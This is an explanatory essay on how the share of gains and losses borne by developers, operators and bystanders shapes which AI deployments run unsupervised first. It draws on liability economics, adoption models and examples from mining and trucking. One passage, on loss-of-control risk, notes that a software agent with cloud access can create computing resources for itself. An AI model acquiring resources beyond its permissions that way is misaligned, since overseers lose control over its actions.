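# Who bears the risk and which AI deployments come first

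## What does it mean to bear the risk of an AI system?

An AI system is autonomous when it works in routine use without a person who must watch it or approve each action. Most systems start out with such a person and work alone only after somebody decides that they can. That step came early in some industries and late in others, and in many it has not come at all. Some explanations attribute the order to technology, with the safest or easiest uses going first. Others attribute it to who profits when the system works and who pays when it fails.

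A mining company that uses a driverless truck to haul ore inside its mine owns the truck, the road, the ore and most of what the truck could hit. The company saves a driver's wages when the truck works through the night, and if the truck hits a loader, the company loses the loader and perhaps a shift's output. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, has a fleet of more than 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines. If the same software drove a privately owned car on a public street, the owner could read on the way to work and the carmaker would make money from selling the feature. A cyclist knocked down by the car would have had no say in its use, would get nothing out of it, and might not recover the cost of treating a broken leg.

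A real case in Texas comes close. Don Burnette, the founder of Kodiak AI, which develops self-driving software for heavy trucks, told the trade magazine FleetOwner that the company made its first delivery with nobody in the cab on private lease roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, using its on-highway trucks. The trucks carry sand for fracking and, according to Kodiak AI, the customer owns them. By March 31, 2026, that customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, was running 28 driverless trucks on 15 routes and had moved about 7,000 loads, The Trucker reports. On the public highway between Dallas and Houston, Kodiak's trucks still had a safety observer on board that September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The observer was not having to take over, and Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of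 the year. On December 1, the company was still approaching its driverless highway debut, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

We would expect that order if ownership matters, but two things complicate the comparison. Highways are faster and busier than lease roads, so difficulty could also explain the delay. And JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that a competitor, Aurora, has a contract to haul sand with 30 autonomous trucks on public roads in the same region.

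### Who gains and who loses

The developer builds the system. The deployer decides to use it, and is also called the operator if it runs the system day to day. The user is the person or firm that the system serves. Workers share a workplace with the system or lose work to it. A third party is someone the system can harm who neither chose it nor has a contract about it. An insurer covers part of someone's loss in return for a premium.

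| Party | Truck in its owner's mine | Same software in a private car |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earns the sale or licence fee; loses future orders if the trucks fail, plus whatever the contract makes it repay | Earns the price of the feature; faces claims from buyers and victims, recalls and bad press |
| Deployer | The mining company: saves wages and runs longer hours; pays for wrecked equipment and lost output | The owner who switches the system on: gains time; risks the car, a lawsuit and dearer insurance |
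| User | The mining company again | The owner again, or a passenger who gets a ride and risks injury |
| Worker | Drivers lose or change their jobs; staff on site can get hurt | Seldom anyone in the car; a road crew is in the position of a third party |
| Third party | Almost nobody inside the gates | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers: gain only if the software drives better than the owner would; risk injury |
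| Insurer | Earns premiums; pays for the damage that the policy covers | Earns premiums; pays for the crashes that the policy covers |

The mining company bears almost all of the gains and losses, but not every loss. If the truck crushes a mechanic's hand, the mechanic has still lost the hand, whatever the company pays. On public roads, it is unclear who the "deployer" is, because the carmaker decides to release the feature and the car's owner decides to switch it on.

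### How a loss reaches a party

The simplest case is damage to the deployer's own property. If a company's truck wrecks the company's loader, the company bears the loss without any court getting involved. If the victim is someone else, the deployer may have to bear the cost through liability, a legal duty to compensate. Contracts can shift that cost again, for instance through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Sellers can also bear the cost of risk through lower prices, without any lawsuit. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of accident law, points out that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a risky one. Customers who misjudge the risk don't put this pressure on the seller.

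Regulators can also fine a firm or take away its licence, and the public can stop buying. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They also explain why concern for reputation restrains some industries but has little effect on others. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the vehicle and its maker, but researchers still dispute what causes the harms that critics attribute to social media feeds, and the companies have faced few consequences for them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when organizations replace staff with AI, similarly divides a deployer's AI risk into reliability, compliance and reputation, and adds all three to the cost of using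 the machine. The model assumes the sizes of these risks, so it offers no evidence on which matters most in practice.

Liability takes two main forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it regardless of how careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

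In Shavell's basic model, an injurer spends *x* on care, and the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h* falls as *x* rises. The socially optimal level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer faces that same sum and so picks the optimal *x*. Under negligence, the injurer picks the same *x* if courts set the standard there, because meeting the standard is cheaper than paying damages.

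Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of an activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless delivery trip is worth $2.50 to the operator. Proper care costs $1 and still leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $20,000 injury, an expected harm of $2. A strictly liable operator expects to pay for both, $3 in total, so it doesn't make the trip. Under negligence, a careful operator pays only the $1, so it makes the trip and gains $1.50, while pedestrians bear the $2 of expected harm. Together they are 50 cents worse off. Shavell's general result is that negligence produces too much of an activity, and that the excess matters more when more harm remains after proper care.

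Negligence law hardly regulates whether a deployer runs an AI system at all, or on how many trips, because those are choices about activity rather than care. Paying a person to watch the system, instead of letting it run autonomously, could count as care if courts can judge whether the watching was worth the wage. If they cannot, negligence law does not govern that choice either, since Shavell extends his result to any behaviour that courts would struggle to include in a negligence standard. Even a perfect rule fails against a deployer who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages that a court could award. Such a deployer has too little incentive to be careful and is too willing to deploy the system.

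The part of the harm that reaches the deployer through any of these channels is internalized loss. The rest stays with others and is externalized loss, which economists call an externality. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this gap for firms that deploy AI under the threat of cyberattack. The firm plans with λ, the breach losses it takes into account, whereas a planner who cared about everybody would plan with (1 + *e*)λ, where *e* is the additional loss to outsiders as a fraction of λ. If a breach costs the firm $10 million and costs its customers and partners another $5 million, *e* is 0.5 and the firm's plans leave out a third of the damage.

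### The claim and its three rivals

The claim is that when two uses of AI rely on comparable technology, the first to run without supervision is the one where a single party receives more of the gains and bears more of the losses from failures, even if the other use is safer.

A deployer who pays for every failure has more reason to keep a human supervisor than one whose failures harm strangers. This counts against the claim that unsupervised AI will come first where the deployer bears the risk, unless the need for permission slows deployment elsewhere. A mining company that risks mostly its own equipment can weigh saved wages against expected damage and decide by itself. On public streets, the people who would bear part of the loss can object through regulators, courts, insurers and elections, and they receive little of the gain that might persuade them to agree. Formal models of adoption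 order can help determine which effect is stronger, but this is mostly an empirical question.

The best-known alternative is that safety decides which deployments come first, and Narayanan and Kapoor are the most useful source for this view. They looked at about 50 applications in which software predicts what a person will do and somebody acts on the prediction, such as criminal risk scoring or screening families for child maltreatment. Most still use decades-old statistical methods, typically regression on a few hand-picked variables. They think a major reason is that testers can't anticipate every condition a complex model will meet in use. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had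 already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it used information that a real ward would not have yet. They add that regulation enforces caution, through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act. Danger also slows learning. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to stay small enough to be safe, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in hours by playing against itself.

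These are good reasons to expect slow adoption where errors are dangerous, but they don't explain as well who adopts first. The Epic tool did reach hospitals, where its flaws came to light. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as what keeps doctors from handing decisions to chatbots. Malpractice liability works by making someone pay, so part of the apparent effect of safety may come from who bears the loss. Safety alone also doesn't explain all resistance to AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions the opposition to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

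On a more deflationary view, machines take over wherever the task is technically easy, and ownership and law matter little. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If ease decides which deployments come first, checkable work should lose its supervisors first, no matter who pays for the mistakes. But a task that is easy to automate may not be safe to automate, because a system may do it well nearly every time and still do terrible damage on the rare occasion when it fails.

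The last rival explanation reverses the claim: autonomy goes first where deployers can shift losses to others, because they keep the savings without bearing the losses from accidents. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, firms that ignore outsiders' losses can deploy more AI than is good for society. There is some historical support for this explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor list garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, aviation and mining as industries in which companies once competed by skimping on safety because they could push the costs onto others. They argue that this race stops once regulation makes companies carry those costs. Mining's inclusion is a reason for caution about the truck example, because a company that owns its site has to pay for damage to its loader, but it took outside pressure to make mining companies pay for harm to their miners.

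Comparing the mine with the street is not enough to decide which explanation is right. A mine has one owner, few bystanders and roads that the company can lay out to suit the trucks, so the claim, the safety view and the ease view all predict that the mine goes first. Only the loss-shedding view predicts that the street does. To tell the other three apart, we need cases in which many people would bear the losses from a safe or easy use, or in which a dangerous use has a single owner.

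### What "safest" and "first" mean

"Safest" has at least three meanings, and which of two systems is safer can depend on the meaning used. One is the fewest accidents per unit of work, such as a mile, a load or a decision. Another is the smallest total expected harm, which also depends on how severe the accidents are and how much work the system does. Suppose a car fleet has one crash per million miles and drives 500 million miles a year, while a truck fleet has ten crashes per million miles and drives 5 million. The cars are ten times safer per mile, but they have 500 crashes a year and the trucks have 50. If the crashes are equally bad, the trucks do less total harm.

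The "safest" deployment can also mean the one whose harm is easiest to contain when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a system's surroundings that matter especially for the risk of losing control of it, including criticality, which is how important the things it touches are, such as a power grid or a cloud platform, and permissions, which are the actions it has authority to take, such as running code or moving money. A haul truck can do damage only inside its pit, while a software agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources for itself. Deployers can limit permissions or stay out of critical settings, but doing so takes money and time, and competition gives them a reason to do less of it than they should.

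"First" is also ambiguous. It can mean the first pilot, such as Kodiak's initial 21-mile sand runs, or the first routine use without supervision, such as the more than 23,500 driverless hours that Atlas's trucks logged in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Trucker. It can also mean reaching a noticeable share of activity, which neither example does in American trucking. Pilots are poor evidence about who bears risk because the developer often covers the losses, watches closely and wants the publicity. From here on, "first" therefore means either the first routine use without supervision or the largest share of activity.

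Share is the harder of the two to measure, because headline figures usually count people who have tried a system. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most American doctors use AI too, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and the doctor still made the decision.

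## Which deployments does economic theory say will come first?

Economists usually start with the party that has the power to deploy a system and assume that it weighs its own gains against its own losses. Let *G* be the total gain from running the system without supervision and *H* the total expected harm. A party that receives a share *a* of the gain, bears a share *b* of the harm and pays a cost *c* to install and run the system will deploy it when

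*aG > bH + c*

Technical ease mostly lowers *c* and safety lowers *H*, while *a* and *b* describe who bears the risk. Costs and accident rates tend to fall as a technology matures, so the deployments with the largest margin should pass this test first.

Here are three invented deployments, each with a total gain of 10 and with *c* left out.

| Deployment | Total harm | Harm the decision-maker bears | Gain the decision-maker receives | Decision-maker's net gain | Society's net gain |
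|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 8 |

A could be a mining company running driverless trucks on its own site. B could be a firm that runs a system among strangers and pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. C could be a city official deciding whether to license a driverless shuttle. The official would be blamed for every accident, while passengers would get nearly all of the benefit.

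If the decision-makers are left to choose, they deploy B first and A second, and C's official refuses to deploy. C is the safest, followed by A and then B. A comes first in neither ranking, although it is the only case in which one party takes all the gains and all the losses.

The rule supports half of the claim. A larger share of the gains does make a deployer move sooner. If C's official could keep all 10, C would be worth 8 to the official and would come first. But a larger share of the losses holds deployment back. If B's deployer had to pay for the full 12, it would give up the project. On this simple account, deployment comes earliest when the deployer keeps the gains and doesn't bear the losses.

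### Adoption across many sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman work out what this means for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society initially believes a disaster will happen with probability μ, and lowers that probability each year without one. If a disaster strikes, sectors that switched want to go back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one.

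A stuck sector does social damage δ per unit of the new technology's quality. The firm that runs the sector bears only the private damage γ, which is at most δ. The difference is externalized loss.

Before any disaster, switching gives a sector some extra output now, at the risk of getting stuck later. The extra output just balances that risk in a sector whose damage equals a threshold *L*, given by

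(*L* − α) / (ρ − *g*ₙ) = (α − *e*^(−*q*)) / (μλη) − *e*^(−*q*) / (ρ − *g*ₒ)

Here α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, *q* is the logarithm of the ratio of the new technology's quality to the old one's, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. *L* rises over time as people grow less worried and the new technology improves relative to the old one.

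A planner who cares about everyone switches a sector once its social damage, δ, is below *L*. A firm switches once its own losses, γ, are below *L*. If the sectors are otherwise alike, firms adopt in order from lowest γ to highest, and δ has no influence on the order. If firms lose the least in the sectors where social damage is greatest, the order is exactly the reverse of the best one. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the kinds of harm for which the gap between social damage and firms' losses is likely to be wide: diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

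Their numerical example shows how wrong the pace of adoption can be, even though the order isn't reversed. The old technology's quality grows at 2% a year and the new one's at 2.6%, from the same starting level. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it. Social damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output, and each firm bears the square root of its sector's damage (γ = √δ).

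With these values, the formula gives a μ of about 0.053 and an *L* of about 2.16 in year 30. By then, the planner would have switched the roughly 29% of sectors with δ below 2.16. Firms switch when √δ is below 2.16, or δ is below 4.67, so about 92% of sectors have adopted. A sector with a social damage of 4 switches around year 29, but it should have waited until about year 40.

With growth of 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the year-30 figures fall to about 14% and 37%. Faster progress slows adoption here because damages grow with the technology's quality. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that this result reverses if damages stay constant, so it is fragile. The rule that firms adopt in order of γ doesn't depend on this result.

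To see what happens to a single owner, we can put three invented uses through the same formula with growth at 2.6%.

| Use | Social damage δ | Private damage γ | Year the firm switches | Best year for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's closed site | 2 | 2 | 29 | 29 |
| Risky use among strangers | 4 | 1.2 | 21 | 40 |
| Safe use among strangers | 1.5 | 1.2 | 21 | 24 |

The owner of the closed site starts in the right year but is the last of the three firms to deploy. The other two start eight years earlier because they can shift losses onto others, and one of them is nearly two decades too early. This is a serious problem for the claim that deployment comes first where a single party bears the risk. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* supports the same conclusion for cyber risk. But the agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks because both assume that firms ignore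 part of the harm.

The model also leaves out variation in firms' share of the gains and anyone's ability to refuse a switch, both of which matter for the claim. Firms bear different shares of the losses but always keep all of their output, so a case like C cannot arise. Any firm that wants to switch does so, whether it operates in a quarry or a city centre.

Even within the model, a single owner could switch earlier if the decision is easy to reverse. The appendix lets η differ between sectors, and η should be low for a company that can put drivers back in its trucks the following week. If the closed site's η were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its owner would switch around year 12, well before both uses among strangers. But the site would then go first because its owner can undo the decision, and a use among strangers that was just as easy to undo would switch even earlier.

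### Taxes and sandboxes

Since firms start too early, a regulator might tax use of the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, because the firm with the lower private damage still finds switching worthwhile first. In the example above, a tax high enough to delay the risky use until year 40 would also delay the closed site until year 40 or later, even though the site's owner would not have adopted too early without the tax. If sectors with higher social damages always have lower private damages, the best uniform tax keeps every sector on the old technology until a certain date and then lets them all switch at once.

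A separate tax for each sector would solve the problem. The right amount depends on the difference between δ and γ, so an owner who already bears all the risk would pay nothing. Setting these taxes would be hard because the regulator would need to know both numbers for every sector.

A regulatory sandbox is less demanding. Firms in sectors with social damages below some cutoff choose when to adopt, and the regulator bars adoption in the other sectors until a set date. With a cutoff of 3 and a date of year 40, the safe use goes ahead in year 21, the closed site in year 29 and the risky use in year 40. The safe use is still three years early, but the order is now right. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some sandbox improves on leaving firms alone whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. They say the sandbox resembles the EU AI Act, which sets different rules for uses it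 classes as high-risk.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) identifies another weakness in taxes. Developers differ in how dangerous they believe their systems are, and a regulator cannot observe those beliefs, so it cannot set the tax that would correct each developer's choice. The paper proposes that the regulator decide whether a system is released immediately or first tried in a sandbox, and after a trial, whether it is released or withdrawn.

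Ideal regulation would thus produce the order that the safety view predicts, at least among otherwise similar sectors, and no regulation would produce the one that the loss-shedding view predicts. Neither would put a use first just because it has a single owner. Under the claim, however, the single owner goes first even when the other use is safer. For that to happen in the table, something must delay the safe use among strangers past year 29, even though its own firm wants to start in year 21 and society would want it to start in year 24.

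### Bargaining and the power to refuse

The likeliest candidate is the difficulty of getting many people to agree. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if people could bargain without cost, they would settle on the arrangement with the largest joint gain, whichever side the law favoured. In case B, the deployer clears 7 while strangers lose 9. If the law allows the deployment, the strangers could offer the deployer 8 to stop and still be better off. If the law lets them refuse, the deployer can afford to offer them at most 7, which is not enough. Either way, B doesn't happen. In case C, the people who stand to gain 9 could give the decision-maker 2 to go ahead. (Paying a city official would be a bribe, but a private decision-maker could take the money.)

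If bargaining were free, C would therefore come first and A second, and B would not go ahead. Who initially bore the risk would affect who paid whom, but not which deployments came first. So the claim depends on bargaining being expensive.

Bargaining is usually difficult when strangers are involved. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumes that parties don't contract around liability rules, because a potential injurer would find it very difficult to reach an agreement with each potential victim. For example, a delivery company cannot negotiate with everyone who might cross the road in front of its vehicles.

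When bargaining fails, the order of deployment depends on who has the right to decide. If a deployer may go ahead until somebody stops it, B comes first, because its victims are too scattered to organize. If the deployer needs consent, A comes first, because its owner needs nobody's agreement, while B and C stall. Changing the law on who needs whose consent therefore changes the order without making any of the three deployments safer.

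A project is much less likely to go ahead when many parties can refuse it. If each party independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, twenty parties will all agree only 36% of the time, and fifty only 8%. Real decisions seldom require unanimity, and a licensing agency can replace thousands of separate consents with one. But the official who signs the licence may be in the position of the decision-maker in case C, who gets plenty of blame if the system fails and little credit if it works. Such an agency could turn down safe deployments for years even if everyone in it acts rationally.

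Coase's earlier work on why firms exist suggests how a company can avoid the negotiation. Using markets is costly, so it is often more efficient to organize production inside one firm, as Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* explains. A mining company that owns the trucks, roads and loading equipment can rearrange all three by giving instructions. But according to the Cato Institute's *Economists and Accountants*, a firm in Coase's theory keeps growing only while the savings on transactions outweigh the diminishing returns to management. No company could internalize the risks of a public road network this way, because it would have to buy everything and employ everyone on it.

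An owner may also know more about the risks than the people whose consent a public deployment needs. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners know how risky restaurants are on average but can't tell one from another, so a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Without liability, every restaurant then takes too little care. A developer whose software is much safer than its competitors' faces a similar problem, because a wary public may judge it by the industry average or the last crash in the news. The owner of a closed site can read its own accident records and act on them the same day.

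### Activity levels

If "first" means the largest share of activity rather than the earliest start, liability law more clearly favours uses that put strangers at risk. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator can ignore the harm it still causes, as with the driverless delivery trips earlier. Shavell's 1980 article adds that under competition, taxi fares cover the cost of driving but not pedestrians' injuries, so passengers take too many rides.

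Shavell also proves that when victims affect the risk too, no liability rule based on care and harm can lead everyone to choose the right level of activity. Drivers and pedestrians would each drive or walk the right amount only if they bore the whole loss, and a rule that moves money from one to the other cannot make both bear all of it.

Strict liability can leave each owner of a driverless car facing only part of the cost of a crash. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a collision that costs each of two car owners $25,000. Each pays for the other's damage and is paid for their own, so each loses $25,000 of the $50,000 total, the same as with no liability at all. Owners therefore travel too many miles and demand too little safety, and Shavell gets essentially the same result when manufacturers pay. He proposes that each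 side pay its damages to the state instead. Each would then bear its own $25,000 loss as well as $25,000 in damages, and so face the full cost of the crash.

If two driverless trucks owned by the same mining company collide and each needs $25,000 of repairs, the company loses $50,000 even if no law makes it liable. At equal risk per mile, it has twice as much reason as a car owner who bears only their own $25,000 repair to slow down, run fewer trips or keep somebody watching.

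Courts may widen this difference as a technology spreads. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) observes that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. An early driverless service might meet both conditions, but a service on every street would no longer be uncommon. Its operator could then bear a smaller share of the losses just as trips and accidents were increasing.

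Negligence law cannot limit the amount of an activity directly, but courts can partly compensate by requiring more care. Shavell's 1980 model suggests that the best standard of care is therefore usually stricter than it would otherwise be, because the extra cost leads people to do less of the activity. For AI, this could justify requiring a human supervisor for somewhat longer than the supervisor's effect on accidents alone would warrant.

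### Learning about harm by deploying

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption depends on how society learns about harms. In their model, it learns as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that many misuses can be discovered without wide adoption. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and asks what changes if harms appear only in real use.

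An example with invented numbers illustrates Gans's two-period model. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 3. The expected damage is 1.2, so using the system for one period loses 0.2 on average. But full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, which waiting would not, and society can then drop a harmful system and keep a good one. The 60% chance of having a good one is worth 0.6 in the second period, or 0.54 if people value the future at nine tenths of the present. Trying the system is therefore worth 0.34 overall.

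If society cannot undo the deployment, the same trial loses 0.38 over the two periods, because a harmful system stays in use. Gans finds that the prospect of learning should then make an optimistic planner more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want to start on a small scale. The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is thus mostly about whether testing can reveal the harm in advance and whether the deployer can reverse the deployment, both of which will differ from one use of AI to another. In a related model, Gans (2024, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*) finds that making firms pay after harm appears often works better than restricting them in advance, partly because firms then take account of harms that are still uncertain.

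If learning about a system requires using it, a single owner has an advantage that the basic decision rule leaves out. A mining company can try driverless trucks on one haul road, bear most of the losses if something goes wrong, keep what it learns and bring the drivers back if the trial fails. Strangers have less reason to object because few of them are at risk. But the lessons may not apply in other settings. Gans notes that testing away from the market works best when conditions stay the same in real use, and is harder to rely on when people change their behaviour in response to the AI. Years of hauling ore among trained staff would reveal little about how pedestrians behave once they learn that the truck always stops for them.

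In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by use and assume that deployment is irreversible. The firm in their model knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care less about harms to others or stand to gain more if the technology succeeds. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by working out how fast it would expand the technology from its own information alone and forbidding anything faster. The firm is free to expand more slowly, and the limit changes as the regulator learns.

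This gives a better reason for single owners to deploy first than excessive caution by regulators. An owner who bears all the gains and losses already has the same incentives as society, so a speed limit on deployment would correct nothing and might stop the owner from acting on its better information. A firm whose system puts outsiders at risk needs the limit, and must wait until the regulator has learned enough, even if its system is safer than the single owner's. This order depends on regulators leaving closed sites largely alone and restraining public uses until they have their own evidence. Actual regulators may not do this, and if they did neither, firms that pass their losses to others would still deploy first.

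## How does it matter whether the developer, the operator or the user pays for harm?

The decision rule in the previous section treats the deployer's share of the losses as fixed. Many AI systems involve at least two companies, a developer that builds the system and an operator that puts it to work, and the law can make either one pay for the same accident. That choice affects whether the operator keeps a person checking the system and how much the developer spends on making it reliable.

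De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this choice with an operator who is also the user. The operator can take a safe action, which brings no benefit and does no harm, or a risky action with a benefit of *V*. If conditions are bad, which happens with probability *q*, the risky action does harm *H* to third parties and the operator loses *d* in reputation. Before acting, the operator can ask an AI system whether conditions are good. The system's accuracy, *p*, is the probability that it has reliable information and answers correctly. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay *k* to check the answer, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m* but doesn't reveal the actual conditions.

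### An example with both rules

Suppose a property company maintains old garden walls and uses an AI system to judge from photographs and sensor readings whether a repair can wait. The numbers are invented. Putting off a repair saves the company $10,000. But three in ten walls are unsound, and an unsound wall left unrepaired falls onto a neighbour's property, does $40,000 of damage and costs the company $2,000 in lost business. The AI's accuracy is 80%, and an employee who checks the photographs and readings catches 80% of its hallucinations.

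If the company has to pay for the damage and has no AI, it repairs every wall, because putting off a repair saves $10,000 but loses $12,600 on average. Out of 1,000 walls, the AI approves a delay for 630 sound ones and 30 unsound ones. The company saves $10,000 on each sound wall and, after damages, loses $32,000 on each unsound one. That comes to a gain of $5.34 million, or $5,340 per wall, before the price of the AI. If the developer pays for the damage, the company gains $8,000 on each unsound wall, and the AI is worth $6,540 per wall.

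Checking all 660 approvals would expose 80 hallucinations, 56 about sound walls and 24 about unsound ones. A liable company would then repair all 80 walls, giving up $10,000 on each sound wall and avoiding a $32,000 loss on each unsound one. It would gain $208,000, an average of $208 across all 1,000 walls, so the 660 checks are worth making if each costs less than about $315. If the developer pays for the damage, checking is worth nothing to the company, because it would put off the repair even after finding a hallucination.

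| | Company pays for the damage | Developer pays for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI per wall, without checks | $5,340 | $6,540 |
| Value of checking per wall, before its cost | $208 | $0 |
| Fallen walls per 1,000, if a check costs $200 | 6 | 30 |

An operator gains from checking only if a bad result would change what it does. If the company finds a hallucination, its estimate of the chance that the wall is unsound returns to 30%, so it repairs the wall only if a collapse would cost it more than about $33,300. If the law split the damage equally between the company and the developer, a collapse would cost the company only $22,000, so it would check no more than if the developer paid for everything.

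If the wall stood between two of the company's own buildings, the company would bear the full $42,000 whatever the law said. De Chiara and his co-authors point out that an operator who suffers all of the harm behaves just like one who is liable for it. With checks at $200 each, this company would keep checking until the AI was about 87% accurate, then let it decide alone. A company that can leave the damage to the developer never checks, however inaccurate the AI is. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the party that bears the whole loss is slow to give up supervision, which again counts against the claim.

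### Price and accuracy

A liable developer expects to pay $1,200 in damages per wall and has to recover that from its customers. Once the developer adds the $1,200 to its price, the company is no better off than if it were liable itself. So developer liability does little to encourage adoption in this example, but the company still stops checking, because it pays the same price whether it checks or not.

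Developer liability can prevent a sale. At an accuracy of 10%, the company would pay at most $4,930 per wall for the AI, while the developer would expect to pay $5,400 in damages. Unless the developer can cheaply improve the system, the developer won't sell it. If the company were liable, it could use the same system with $200 checks and gain about $360 per wall, so the company and the developer could agree on a price.

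De Chiara and colleagues also argue that developer liability can reduce adoption at a given price, but their argument doesn't work. They say an operator with a lot of reputation to lose might avoid the AI because it knows it will have little incentive to check the output. But an operator that doesn't have to pay damages can still run the same checks as a liable one, and it loses less whenever a check misses something, so it should be at least as willing to use the AI. The conditions in their proof can all hold only if checks catch more than 100% of hallucinations.

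Their related result about reputation does hold. An operator that would lose enough business or professional standing will check the AI even if the developer pays the damages. It may also use and check an AI that is too inaccurate for a liable operator to bother with. In the wall example, the company's reputational loss would have to rise from $2,000 to more than $33,300. An architecture firm could plausibly have that much at stake, but an anonymous property company probably would not.

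The main argument for developer liability is that it gives developers a reason to make their technology more accurate. De Chiara and his co-authors assume that buyers know how good the technology generally is but can't see how much a particular developer has improved on it. A developer that pays no damages then has no reason to spend money on improvements, because it can't charge more for them. A liable developer saves $60 in expected damages per wall for every percentage point of accuracy it adds.

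These improvements can be worth more than the checks. At $200 per check, checking leaves the company and the developer together about $76 better off per wall. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% without any checks leaves them $83 better off, before subtracting the cost of the improvement. The neighbours may still prefer the checks, since between 28 and 29 walls in 1,000 would fall without them, compared with 6 if the company checked. The two outcomes are about equally good only if damages fully make up for a fallen wall.

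De Chiara and his co-authors find that operator liability can be the better rule only where it leads the operator to check. Above a certain accuracy, developer liability is always better, because checking is worth little or nothing even to a liable operator, while a liable developer still has a reason to improve the system. The best rule may therefore change from operator liability to developer liability as a technology matures. In our example, the change would come somewhere below 87% accuracy.

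This argument depends heavily on buyers being unable to observe a system's accuracy. If they could, for instance because an independent laboratory tested every system, a liable operator would pay more for a safer one. This would give the developer the right incentive to invest and the operator the right incentive to check. Good public testing would therefore make operator liability the best rule at any level of accuracy.

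A compromise is to hold the operator liable unless it checked the AI's output, in which case the developer pays. This can lead the operator to check too much and in the wrong way. Suppose a court can establish whether the operator checked but not what it found. The operator can then escape $1,200 of expected damages per wall by checking every approval, so it would pay up to about $1,820 for a check that is really worth $315. It would then put off the repair whatever the check found. A legal duty to have a person review the AI's output could therefore lead to many checks that don't make anyone safer.

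### When the responsible party cannot pay

These results all assume that whoever is liable can pay. If the property company has only $20,000, a court can order it to pay $40,000 but can't collect more than half. The company then has $22,000 at stake, including the lost business, so it doesn't check the AI's approvals. It would also put off repairs without any AI, because it would save $10,000 and lose only $6,600 on average. Counting the neighbours' uncompensated losses, each delay does more harm than good.

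Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Raising the damages would make no difference, because the company couldn't pay those either. The problem could be common with AI, because a small firm or a single person can deploy a system that could do far more harm than they could pay for.

Hay and Spier (2005), as summarized by De Chiara and his co-authors, studied who should be liable when a product's users harm other people. Making users alone liable gives the best result if they can pay in full and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be desirable to hold the manufacturer liable for the shortfall.

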